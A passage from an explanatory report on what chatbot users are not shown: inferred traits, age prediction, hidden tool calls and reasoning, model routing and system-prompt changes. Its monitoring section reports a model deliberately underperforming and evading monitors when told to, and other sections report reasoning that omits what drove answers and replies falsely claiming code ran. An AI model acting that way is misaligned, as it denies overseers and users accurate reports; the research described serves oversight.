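The synthetic conversations probably made the task too easy, since models wrote them under instructions to make the trait show. With real participants, the displayed age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average after six turns. Even that figure overstates how well the probes worked. All 19 participants had degrees and nearly all were between 18 and 34, so a panel that always displayed "adult, female, college-educated" would have scored about 86%. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was lower for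 women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%).

The percentage beside each trait is also confusing. It is the output of a formula fitted to invented conversations, but it looks like the chance that the guess is right. Reading 80% as a probability would be justified only if guesses shown at 80% were right about 80% of the time for real users, and the accuracy figures do not test this. Because each category has its own probe, the panel could give high scores to "male" and "female" at once. A pinned 100% only records the user's choice.

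A model can carry information that it does not use. A probe may detect a user's age in the activations during a question about chemistry, even if age has no effect on the reply. Steering is better evidence of use, because it shows that changing the activations changes the reply. But a large artificial change may produce effects that the model's own, weaker signal would not.

### Do inferred traits change ordinary answers?

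*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports probing and steering on three newer open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Its method compresses the models' activations into a "user vector" from which probes can read users' traits with little loss of accuracy. That would make a dashboard easier to build, but it doesn't settle whether the models rely on those traits.

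Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested reliance more directly. For each of 50 scenarios, they wrote two matching versions of a conversation with GPT-4o, both ending with the same request for five films. In one version, the user hinted at an identity, for example by mentioning Kwanzaa, using the slang "no cap" or asking about playground games. In the other, neutral remarks replaced the hints.

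The tests covered nine identities and five open models, and the film recommendations shifted significantly in 31 of the 45 combinations. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the films on all five models, while hints that the user was white changed them on none, so white users got roughly the same films as users who neither stated nor hinted at an identity.

The researchers then compared the activations in the two versions. Where hints strongly affected the films recommended, conversations with larger differences in activations generally had larger changes in recommendations, with correlations as high as 0.87. On three of the models, they also removed the component of the activations that the hints had added. This could suppress the shift in recommendations, and it often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased stereotyping. Removing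 one trait's influence without disturbing another's worked only for some models and traits.

This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the hints occurred in the conversation and the researchers removed the signal instead of adding one. But it doesn't show what the signal represents. A user who mentions Kwanzaa reveals an interest and possibly a race, and the film suggestions could be based on either. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) examines this problem for high-stakes questions. On conversations from two existing datasets, its probes did better than both random guessing and always choosing the most common group, but only in some of the later layers. This is a much weaker result than TalkTuner's 94% to 98%.

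It is also hard to observe a model inferring a trait. To trace how one model infers a user's gender, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a prompt that requires the model to state it. The user mentions liking heavy weights at the gym and asks for the information box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about them, which includes an entry for gender. A model that fills in this entry when asked might not use a guess about gender when recommending a gym.

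The distinction between topic and trait matters less to users than to researchers. Either way, something a user mentioned in passing has changed a later answer, and nothing in the answer shows this.

### When the assistant is only guessing

An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, argue that assistants that act without being asked, such as one that runs a home, should keep track of how good their evidence is about what the user wants. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. They write that existing assistants typically choose actions based on the predicted likelihood that the user will like them, which does not show how reliable the prediction is.

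Suppose an assistant estimates a 60% chance that a user wants the blinds closed. It might have watched the user on 100 evenings and seen the blinds closed on 60 of them, which gives a standard 95% interval for the true rate of about 50% to 69%. It might instead have watched on five evenings and seen them closed on three, which gives an interval of about 23% to 88%. Or it might have no data on this user and be relying on a survey in which 60% of other people closed their blinds.

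In the first case, the user's habits do vary, and asking every evening would be a nuisance. The assistant might close the blinds, since that is easy to reverse. If it has observed only five evenings, or none, it would learn something by asking. An and colleagues add that the question should address the information the assistant lacks. If it has no general information about the user, it can ask whether they usually want the blinds closed in afternoon sun. If it has that information but can't tell what they want today, it can ask whether they are working at a screen.

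The same record would improve explanations. Users can dispute a statement such as "You accepted this on the last three workdays", or an admission that a suggestion rests mostly on other people's behaviour. TalkTuner's percentage offers neither kind of explanation. Its "unknown" label helped somewhat by distinguishing a lack of evidence from a guess. An and colleagues also caution that showing uncertainty does not always lead to appropriate trust and can sometimes make users rely more on wrong suggestions.

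### ChatGPT's age prediction

TalkTuner was a laboratory prototype, but OpenAI now uses a person's inferred age to decide which version of ChatGPT they get. In January 2026, it began rolling out a separate model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the age of the account, the times of day when the person is active, patterns of use over time and the person's stated age. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, also lists the general topics of conversation. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up.

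Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed accounts that its system classifies as belonging to minors in ChatGPT for Teens, which limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, and content that promotes dangerous challenges or extreme dieting. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes break reminders and homework reminders that steer students towards a tutoring mode. OpenAI does not show ads in these accounts.

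When the system moves an adult into the teen version of ChatGPT, they get an email and an in-app prompt to verify their age. Users can also see their age category under Settings > Account > Age, which is more than most chatbots show about traits they may infer in conversation. But the setting shows only the category, and OpenAI describes no way to see the prediction's confidence level or the signals that determined it.

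An adult mistaken for a teenager can correct the error by giving Persona, an outside company, a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. After verification, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were put in the teen version and objected to the verification process as an invasion of privacy. Users can also object by email to the use of their data for age prediction.

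The opposite error is harder to notice. If the system mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, the account stays the same, so the user gets no message. The settings page would show the wrong category, but it does not offer "Verify age" to accounts classed as adult, and many 15-year-olds would not want to use it anyway. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The same article mentioned roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, which would mean about 12 million misclassified minors.

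Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by an American child-advocacy group, describes a test of this error. Testers behaved like young teenagers while using accounts they had registered as adults. Fowler (2026), writing from inside the same organisation in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, says the test used about 1,000 prompts over a week. The testers talked about puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT did not move any of the accounts to the teen version.

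Some of OpenAI's signals depend on long-term patterns, so a week of acting as a teenager is not the same as months of use by a real one. The test also can't give an error rate. But its result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information.

ChatGPT did respond to what the testers had written, and in one reply it discussed how people develop at 13. The language model adapted that reply to a 13-year-old, but the system that sets the protections classed the account as an adult's. A parent who saw the reply might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the teen protections were on.

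### The price of showing an inference

Most of TalkTuner's participants wanted to see the chatbot's guesses about them. One said that if the chatbot's model of the user was always there, she would rather see and adjust it than have it invisible. But five participants called the display uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy, some about targeted advertising. One participant noted that a wrong guess could hurt a man whose friends already tease him for seeming feminine. Correct guesses could also hurt. Another participant imagined a poor user having to set their own status to "low" to get suitable advice.

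Displaying an inferred trait also creates its own privacy risk. A guess about someone's income is of little use to an advertiser while it is spread across thousands of activations. To show it, the provider must create a readable label, which it could then store, sell or hand to a court. *Language Models Model Us*, an earlier forum post, notes that users might prefer that models not routinely infer their gender, ethnicity or beliefs. Hiding the label does not satisfy that preference if the guess still shapes the answers.

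The case for disclosing age predictions is strong. OpenAI already has the label, it changes the product, and users need to know about it to object. OpenAI could also show which kinds of signal mattered most without collecting more data, though this might help teenagers evade the system. The case for a permanent panel of traits like TalkTuner's is weaker, because its guesses were often wrong and it would create sensitive labels for every user, including those who never look at it. A provider could instead create the labels only on request and delete them after the conversation.

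Yan and colleagues tried to remove a trait's influence altogether. Doing so would avoid the labels but would not suit everyone. For example, the man who received suggestions for dresses would have welcomed conventional menswear.

Without a dashboard, users can still adapt the temporary-chat comparison used for memories. They can ask the same question in separate unpersonalised chats, changing only the stated gender, age or budget. If the suggested flights to Hawaii differ, the trait may be the reason. This test is as rough as the one for memories, and it works only for traits that the user thinks to vary.

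## Tools and reasoning that users are not shown

Before answering, an assistant may search the web, run a program or write pages of reasoning. A language model can only produce text, so other software has to carry out the searches and run the programs. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a safety document for two reasoning models that the company has since retired, lists tools for web browsing, running Python code, analysing files, making images and storing memories. Users see some of this activity, but often through the model's own description of it.

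### How a tool call works

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of household expenses and asks for the year's total. If the assistant has a tool for running Python, the request goes through five steps.

| Step | What happens | What a chat user normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Description | The product's software adds a description of each tool to the model's context (the text it receives): its name, what it does and what inputs it takes | At most, a menu of some tools |
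| 2. Call | The model writes a message in a set format that names the tool and supplies the inputs, here a short program that adds up a column | Often a status line, sometimes the code after a click |
| 3. Execution | The software recognises the message and runs the program | A progress indicator at most |
| 4. Result | The software adds the output, or an error message, to the context | Sometimes the output or a list of links |
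| 5. Answer | The model writes its reply, or makes another call | The reply |

A tool runs only if the model writes a call that the software recognises, as with the "bio" tool that saved ChatGPT's memories. The sentence "I ran the code, and the total is $41,380" is part of the reply rather than a call, so the model can write it whether or not any code ran. Models learn from text in which people report running programs, which makes the sentence a likely continuation of a request for a calculation. Unless the provider has built a check, the software displays the sentence without comparing it with the record of calls. Specific details don't make such a statement more reliable, as the invented "memory-wipe events" in Rehberger's printout showed.

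The entry that the software creates when it runs a tool is better evidence. If the product shows this entry, the user can open it and see the program and its output. The entry establishes that the program ran, but the program may still have added up the wrong column. A block of code inside the reply is weaker evidence, because the model can write out a program without running it. If there is no entry, either the model made no tool call or the product doesn't show calls of that kind, and the user may be unable to tell which.

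Asking a model "Did you really run it?" does not help much, because the model writes its answer the same way it writes any other reply. If the tool call and its result are still in the context, the model can report them. If the software has dropped them, the model can only produce a plausible account from what remains. Likewise, if an application doesn't send the encrypted reasoning back with the next request, a model asked how it reached an answer no longer has the text it is supposed to explain.

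The user can check the total for the household expenses by adding up the column in the spreadsheet, and can check a web search by opening the links. A task that took dozens of tool calls is harder to check, especially since some models choose their tools while they reason. According to the system card, o3 and o4-mini could crop an image, search the web or analyse data partway through a chain of thought, the usual name for a model's intermediate reasoning. A list of calls would show what the models searched for, but any explanation they wrote of why they relied on one result and ignored another would be in the reasoning.

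### Why OpenAI hides the reasoning

OpenAI explained why it hides the chain of thought from users in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of its o1 models. Its main argument was that it can monitor the chain of thought for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user, if the text is readable and faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produces the answer. This works only if training has not taught the model to write reasoning that merely looks good. OpenAI therefore decided against training the chain of thought to follow its policies or please users. The resulting text may contain things that OpenAI would not allow in an answer, and it did not want to show users such text.

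The company gave two other reasons, user experience and competitive advantage. It acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages. To partly make up for them, it trained the model to repeat useful ideas from the reasoning in its answer, and it showed users a summary of the reasoning written by a model.

The monitoring argument is a good reason not to train on the reasoning but a weaker reason to hide it, because OpenAI could publish the text and still keep users' reactions out of training. Publication might make that harder, since customers would complain about confusing or offensive passages and the company would be tempted to clean them up. Competitive advantage is a more direct reason for secrecy. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interpreted this reason as meaning that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their own models on its reasoning.

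Willison objected to the policy as a developer who wanted to know how a model had handled a complex prompt. He called the loss of those details "a big step backwards". When an answer is wrong, the reasoning might show which instruction the model misread. OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 tokens for reasoning, and o1-preview could produce at most 32,768 tokens in total, so about three quarters of the maximum output could be hidden.

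Summaries have since become common. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) write in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all appear to show users a summary instead of the original reasoning. A summary saves the user from reading many pages, but it can leave out important information. Suppose the model could not read two rows of the expenses spreadsheet and guessed their values. Its reasoning might mention the guess, while the summary says only that the model added up the monthly expenses. The user can't see the original reasoning, so they can't tell that the summary left out the guess.

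### Whether the reasoning is faithful

Even the full reasoning may leave out something that affected the answer. Researchers test this by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out a typical procedure, which it applies to three small open models:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question. Suppose it chooses B.
2. The researchers pick a different option at random, such as D, and add a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
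3. The model answers the new version. The researchers keep only the cases in which it switches to D.
4. They check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

The model switched after the professor's opinion appeared, so the opinion probably influenced it. A chain of thought that mentions only the merits of D has left out part of the explanation. (Some switches may be chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question.)

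In 2025 Anthropic published a study of this kind on models including DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the models often failed to mention what had driven their answers, and they disclosed some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. In the other 75% of those cases, someone who read all the reasoning would not have learned that the hint had mattered.

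*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models did. But *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that the earlier paper tested only sycophancy hints, which suggest that the user favours a particular answer, on questions from a single benchmark. How often a model discloses a hint seems to depend on the model, the task and the hint, so no single percentage applies to every product.

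*Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a newer paper, reports a keyword analysis in which 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hints, compared with 28.6% of the answers. Someone who saw only the answers would therefore have missed most of the acknowledgements. This supports OpenAI's view that the reasoning is worth monitoring. It also casts some doubt on the idea that an answer can make up for hidden reasoning, although OpenAI's hosted models may behave differently from the open models tested.

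Keyword counts can also mislead, since a model may mention a hint only to reject it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a chain of thought might accurately give the chemical argument that led the model to D but leave out the professor's opinion, which made the model consider D in the first place.

An incomplete account can be as bad for oversight as a false one if it omits what the reader needed to know. *Lie to Me* describes research that separates faithfulness from *monitorability* for this reason. That research found that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because they leave out key factors.

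Researchers can also test faithfulness by changing the reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes an earlier study that did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, the answer probably did not depend on that half. Ordinary users who see only a summary of the reasoning cannot run these tests.

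### When the provider does the monitoring

Companies may still monitor reasoning that they hide from users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, says the company monitors the full record of what Astra and similar models do inside OpenAI, including their chains of thought. OpenAI has also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour, such as exceeding the limits of a task, wherever outside customers use Astra with tools. It says this system parallels the internal one and takes significant computing power.

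Supervision can therefore move from the user to the provider instead of disappearing. In some ways this is an improvement, because few people would read thousands of words of reasoning about a spreadsheet, but an automated monitor can read all of it every time. It can also look for patterns that a single customer would not notice.

But the provider and the user are looking for different things. A monitor might flag an attempt to open files unrelated to the household expenses. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests it would flag an honest mistake, such as adding up the wrong column. The overview also doesn't describe any way for users to find out what the monitor flagged in their own sessions. Users have to trust that OpenAI is looking for the right problems and will act on them even when that is bad for business, which in Lee and See's terms is trust in OpenAI's purpose.

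OpenAI also reports that this kind of monitoring has become less reliable. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

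These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do when instructed to, rather than how often it hides something from customers. In other OpenAI tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

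The fall in flags is encouraging, but the fall in monitorability makes it harder to interpret. A monitor raises fewer flags if the model behaves better, but also if the model reveals less of what it is doing. To the extent that the flags depended on the chain of thought, both could have contributed. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass the model's activations through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between written words. The experts worried that other companies would take the technique further, until no human could follow a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who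 now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. If reasoning did move into the activations, publishing the chain of thought would no longer show it to users, and the provider would lose much of its own view as well.

### What people do with displayed reasoning

Displayed reasoning could help users by showing them where to look for errors, which would raise d from the insurance example (the chance that a check finds an error). It could also harm them by making the answer sound careful, which would lower p (the error rate that the user expects). Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have found some evidence of both effects.

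Palod and colleagues studied people who could follow an explanation but probably could not solve the problem themselves. They gave high-school graduates hard mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different kind of explanation.

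| What participants saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

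People who saw the full reasoning made better judgments overall because they accepted more of the right answers. They accepted almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones, so the reasoning did not help them reject wrong answers. These results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that reasoning made people accept more answers whether or not they were correct. The summary, which is closest to what chat users usually see, made little difference.

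The group shown arguments for and against the answer did best on wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a seven-point difference between groups could easily be due to chance. The idea deserves a larger test, because a provider could offer such arguments without revealing any hidden reasoning.

People judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning helpful. When they rated a full reasoning text as helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, although only half of the answers in the experiment were right. They judged the answer correctly in 55.8% of these cases, compared with 66.7% when they found the reasoning unhelpful, perhaps because reasoning that seemed poor made them more cautious.

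A larger experiment gives clearer evidence that seeing an AI's reasoning can make people defer to it too much. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. A formula determined which candidates were worth hiring, based on ratings for education, experience and personality fit, and gave personality fit the most weight. Participants studied ten past decisions. For each new candidate, they made their own choice, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and then made a final choice. One group saw a brief version of the model's reasoning, another saw a longer version, and the third saw only the words "AI is thinking".

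For the first 20 candidates, neither the participants nor the AI knew the personality rating. For the next 20, only the participants knew it, and the researchers told them that the AI did not. Participants overruled the AI more often for these candidates, as they should have, but those who saw reasoning still agreed with the AI more than those who did not.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Longer reasoning |
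|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, neither side has the extra rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, only the participant has it | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from having it | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

The researchers registered their plan in advance, assigned people to groups at random and paid them for correct decisions, so this is fairly good evidence that displaying reasoning caused the extra agreement, though the effects are modest. Part of the difference in accuracy gains may come from the first round, where following the AI more closely helped people slightly and left them less room to improve. Participants never learned whether their decisions were right, so they couldn't discover that they were deferring too much. A real manager might discover this eventually, or might never learn how the rejected candidates would have done.

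Explanations do not always change how people feel about a decision. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explaining an AI system's verdict or its uncertainty had no effect on participants' confidence. Average confidence out of 7 was 5.78 with uncertainty explanations, 5.70 with verdict explanations and 5.78 with no explanation. Participants' ratings of their own reliance on the system did not differ either. The explanations were written for users and were not chains of thought, and self-rated reliance can differ from actual reliance.

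The format of the reasoning also seems to affect how well people find errors in it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people the same kinds of problem with reasoning in six formats, some of it containing planted errors. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located the planted error 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the error-free texts. When the reasoning set out a plan first and then followed it, they located 57.1% of the planted errors and wrongly reported an error in 19.2% of the error-free texts. Yet slightly more participants preferred the planned format overall (26%, against 22% for the step-by-step format).

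The gap in locating errors is large, but the difference in false alarms amounts to only about three answers, because each participant judged each format once in this part of the study. The format without step-by-step reasoning scored 60%, but it gave participants little to search for errors, so it is a poor baseline for judging whether reasoning helps. The results suggest that providers should not choose a format by asking users which one they like.

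Participants in that study also had an easier task than most users, because the researchers planted errors that were visible in the text. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared visible errors with omissions. They showed 800 people an AI system's moral judgment of a scene, with reasoning that was either sound or flawed, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People reported one in 69.0% of the texts with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those that skipped an important step. Since they also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound texts, some of the correct reports were probably guesses. Confident wording made people less likely to report errors but did not noticeably change how much they agreed with the judgment or said they trusted the system.

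Every participant saw some reasoning, so this experiment cannot show whether they would have done better without it. But it does show a weakness in relying on users to read the chain of thought. Participants found omissions the hardest flaw to notice, and omissions were also the most common flaw that Park and colleagues found in the ordinary reasoning of six models. When a model leaves out a hint that changed its answer, readers have even less evidence that something is missing, because the remaining argument may be coherent.

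## Changes of model and instructions without notice

The model that answers a message, and the instructions it receives, can change while the chat window stays the same. A different model may answer a follow-up question, or a company may rewrite the system prompt overnight. Users may then rely on expectations they formed under a different model or different instructions.

### How ChatGPT chose a model

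OpenAI made routing a central part of ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that quickly decides between them. The router takes into account:

- the type of conversation
- how complex the request is
- whether it needs tools
- what the user explicitly asks for, for example by writing "think hard about this".

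OpenAI keeps training the router on data from real use, including when users switch models themselves, which answers they prefer and how often answers are correct, so how it chooses a model can change over time. At launch, smaller "mini" models took over once a user reached a usage limit.

The choice of model affects how often the answer is right. The system card gives results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models answered without searching the web. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the right and wrong answers.

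| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| Fast model | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| Mini reasoning model | 22% | 26% | 52% |

These error rates come from hard questions, so they don't represent everyday use, but they suggest that some switches are easier to notice than others. A user moved to the mini model would see it decline about half the questions, but a user moved from the reasoning model to the fast one would mostly get wrong answers in place of right ones, and the wrong answers can look just as good.

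GPT-5 may not have been the first ChatGPT model to use a router. After its launch, Fortune (2025) noted that outsiders could not rule out that GPT-4 had used one too.

### Switching for safety

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon also use the router to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

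Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model, complained that some answers came from a different one. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI was testing a system that might switch models in the middle of a chat when the conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (reposted in Willison, 2025). He said that the system decided separately for each message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active when they asked.

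The Decoder noted that this went further than the earlier announcement, which gave acute distress as its example. Users had also identified a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety" that OpenAI had apparently not mentioned. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the routing off and that it was not very clear when a switch happened. However, in *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes seeing a message that GPT-5 had written the answer, while the menu still showed GPT-4o.

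Disclosing a model switch only when users ask is weak, because they have to suspect the switch before they can ask about it. If the product routes each message separately, the answer can also mislead them. A user who writes about a bereavement and gets an oddly formal reply might ask, "Which model are you?" That question is not emotional, so the router may send it to the usual model, which could correctly give its own name. The user would then wrongly conclude that the usual model had also written the formal reply.

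A month later, OpenAI changed which model handled conversations involving distress. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 3 October made the fast model, GPT-5 Instant, as good as the reasoning model at responding to distress. The router then began sending these conversations to Instant if the user had selected automatic routing or a non-reasoning model.

### What ChatGPT shows now

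Paying users now mostly choose how long ChatGPT should think, from Instant to Extra High, with a separate Pro option on some plans. They can also leave the model set to "Latest", which lets OpenAI decide which model they use. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* stated that Instant would no longer move to a higher level for complex requests on the Plus and Pro plans, even if the user asked it to "think harder". But ChatGPT could "still switch automatically for safety". OpenAI has since removed the sentence about safety switches, though the practice may continue. Neither version of the page mentions notifying users of such a switch.

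Reaching a usage limit can also change the model. On the $200 Pro plan, ChatGPT automatically switches users who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance to GPT-5.6 Thinking at the Medium level. It shows when the allowance resets if that information is available.

Even a correct label may not tell users how long a model thinks. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time of two settings, Standard and Light, because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It also reduced the Extended setting by mistake and did not restore it until 4 February, so for 25 days people who chose Extended got less thinking under the same name. The release notes list the January change in an entry dated 4 February, so it is unclear from them whether OpenAI told users at the time.

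### A visible fallback and a hidden one

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, also switches models for safety, but it notifies the user. Small AI systems called classifiers check each request for risky topics, including offensive hacking techniques and some areas of biology. If a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude Opus model usually answers it instead.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice when the model has switched, and that the answer carries the name of the model that wrote it. The model menu also changes to Opus and stays there until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation and they decide what to do. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes much the same design for two newer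 models, though these block outright any attempt to extract their internal reasoning.

The notice does not make the decision fully transparent. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memories, search results and files. A chemistry student's request for help with a timetable could in principle trigger a switch because of an attached file. Anthropic does not describe a way to see which passage caused the switch.

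At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards applied to requests for help with building the most advanced language models. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answer less effective. The original system card, which Willison (2026) quotes, stated that this "will not be visible to the user". Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the passage was in a 319-page document and that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

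Researchers and developers, including some who usually agree with Anthropic about safety, objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make the safeguard visible. By 11 June, it had revised its *System Card* (2026) to describe an ordinary fallback to Opus.

The hidden version was harder to supervise than a silent change of model. After a switch, the second model still answers as well as it can. Fable 5's weakened answers would have come from the model the user had selected, so an accurate label naming the model would not have revealed the weakening. The doubt also extended well beyond the 0.03%, because anyone who got poor advice on training a model could wonder whether it was a mistake or had been weakened deliberately.

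| Change | What sets it off | What the user sees | Can the user prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's safety routing, September 2025 | A sensitive or emotional topic | The model's name on request; in some cases a message with the answer | No |
| GPT-6 Pro's weekly limit on the $200 plan, 2026 | A used-up allowance | The reset time, if available | Only by staying within the limit |
| Fable 5's original limit on AI development | A request about building advanced models | Nothing | No |
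| Fable 5's current fallback | A flagged request | A notice and the name of the model that answered | Yes, but the conversation pauses |

### The change to Grok's instructions

A company can also change a chatbot's behaviour without changing the model. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X.

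xAI blamed its system prompt. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, the company wrote that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the person had got around xAI's review process. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, after Grok briefly censored some sources.

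The company promised stricter checks on changes to the prompt and a 24-hour team to watch for bad answers. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and compare versions of a file.

xAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders had no record of the prompt with which to confirm it. They noticed the change because its results were bizarre and public. If someone had told Grok to be slightly kinder to one political party, each reply might have looked reasonable on its own, and no single user would have had much reason to complain.

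Publishing a chatbot's system prompt makes unannounced changes to it easier to find, provided the company posts the prompt it actually uses. Most people who chat with Grok will never read its prompt, but they can benefit if a journalist or researcher does. Publication does not stop a company from making bad changes. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI reversed changes to Grok's prompt after the chatbot gave racist responses.

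### What the companies publish

In May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies that published their system prompts, according to Techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. One of Grok's instructions described it as "extremely skeptical".

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, but the document does not include the instructions that ChatGPT is using on a given day. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI announced a "Personality System Prompt Update" that would make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, but did not include the new wording. OpenAI also tests whether its models reveal secrets in a system prompt when users try to extract them.

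OpenAI states in its system card for GPT-5 that system prompts affect a model's output less than training does. Their effect can still be important. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to people who talked about suicide and self-harm, and it largely dealt with this by changing its Claude app's system prompt. A later edit could undo the improvement, so outside experts have good reason to want to read the prompt.

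A published system prompt may also leave out the tool descriptions, which can include detailed instructions about when to search or what to quote. Willison noted in 2025 that Anthropic's published prompts for Claude 4 omitted these descriptions, and he read them in a leaked copy. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, but its announcement did not mention tool descriptions. OpenAI's notice of the January update contained neither the system prompt nor the tool descriptions.

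### Mode error

Long before chatbots existed, people made *mode errors*, which happen when an operator acts on a wrong belief about which mode a machine is in. Nadine Sarter and David Woods described their research on these errors among airline pilots in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). Automation in newer aircraft had many modes and could switch between them without a command from the pilot, so pilots had to keep track of what it was doing as well as what they had told it to do.

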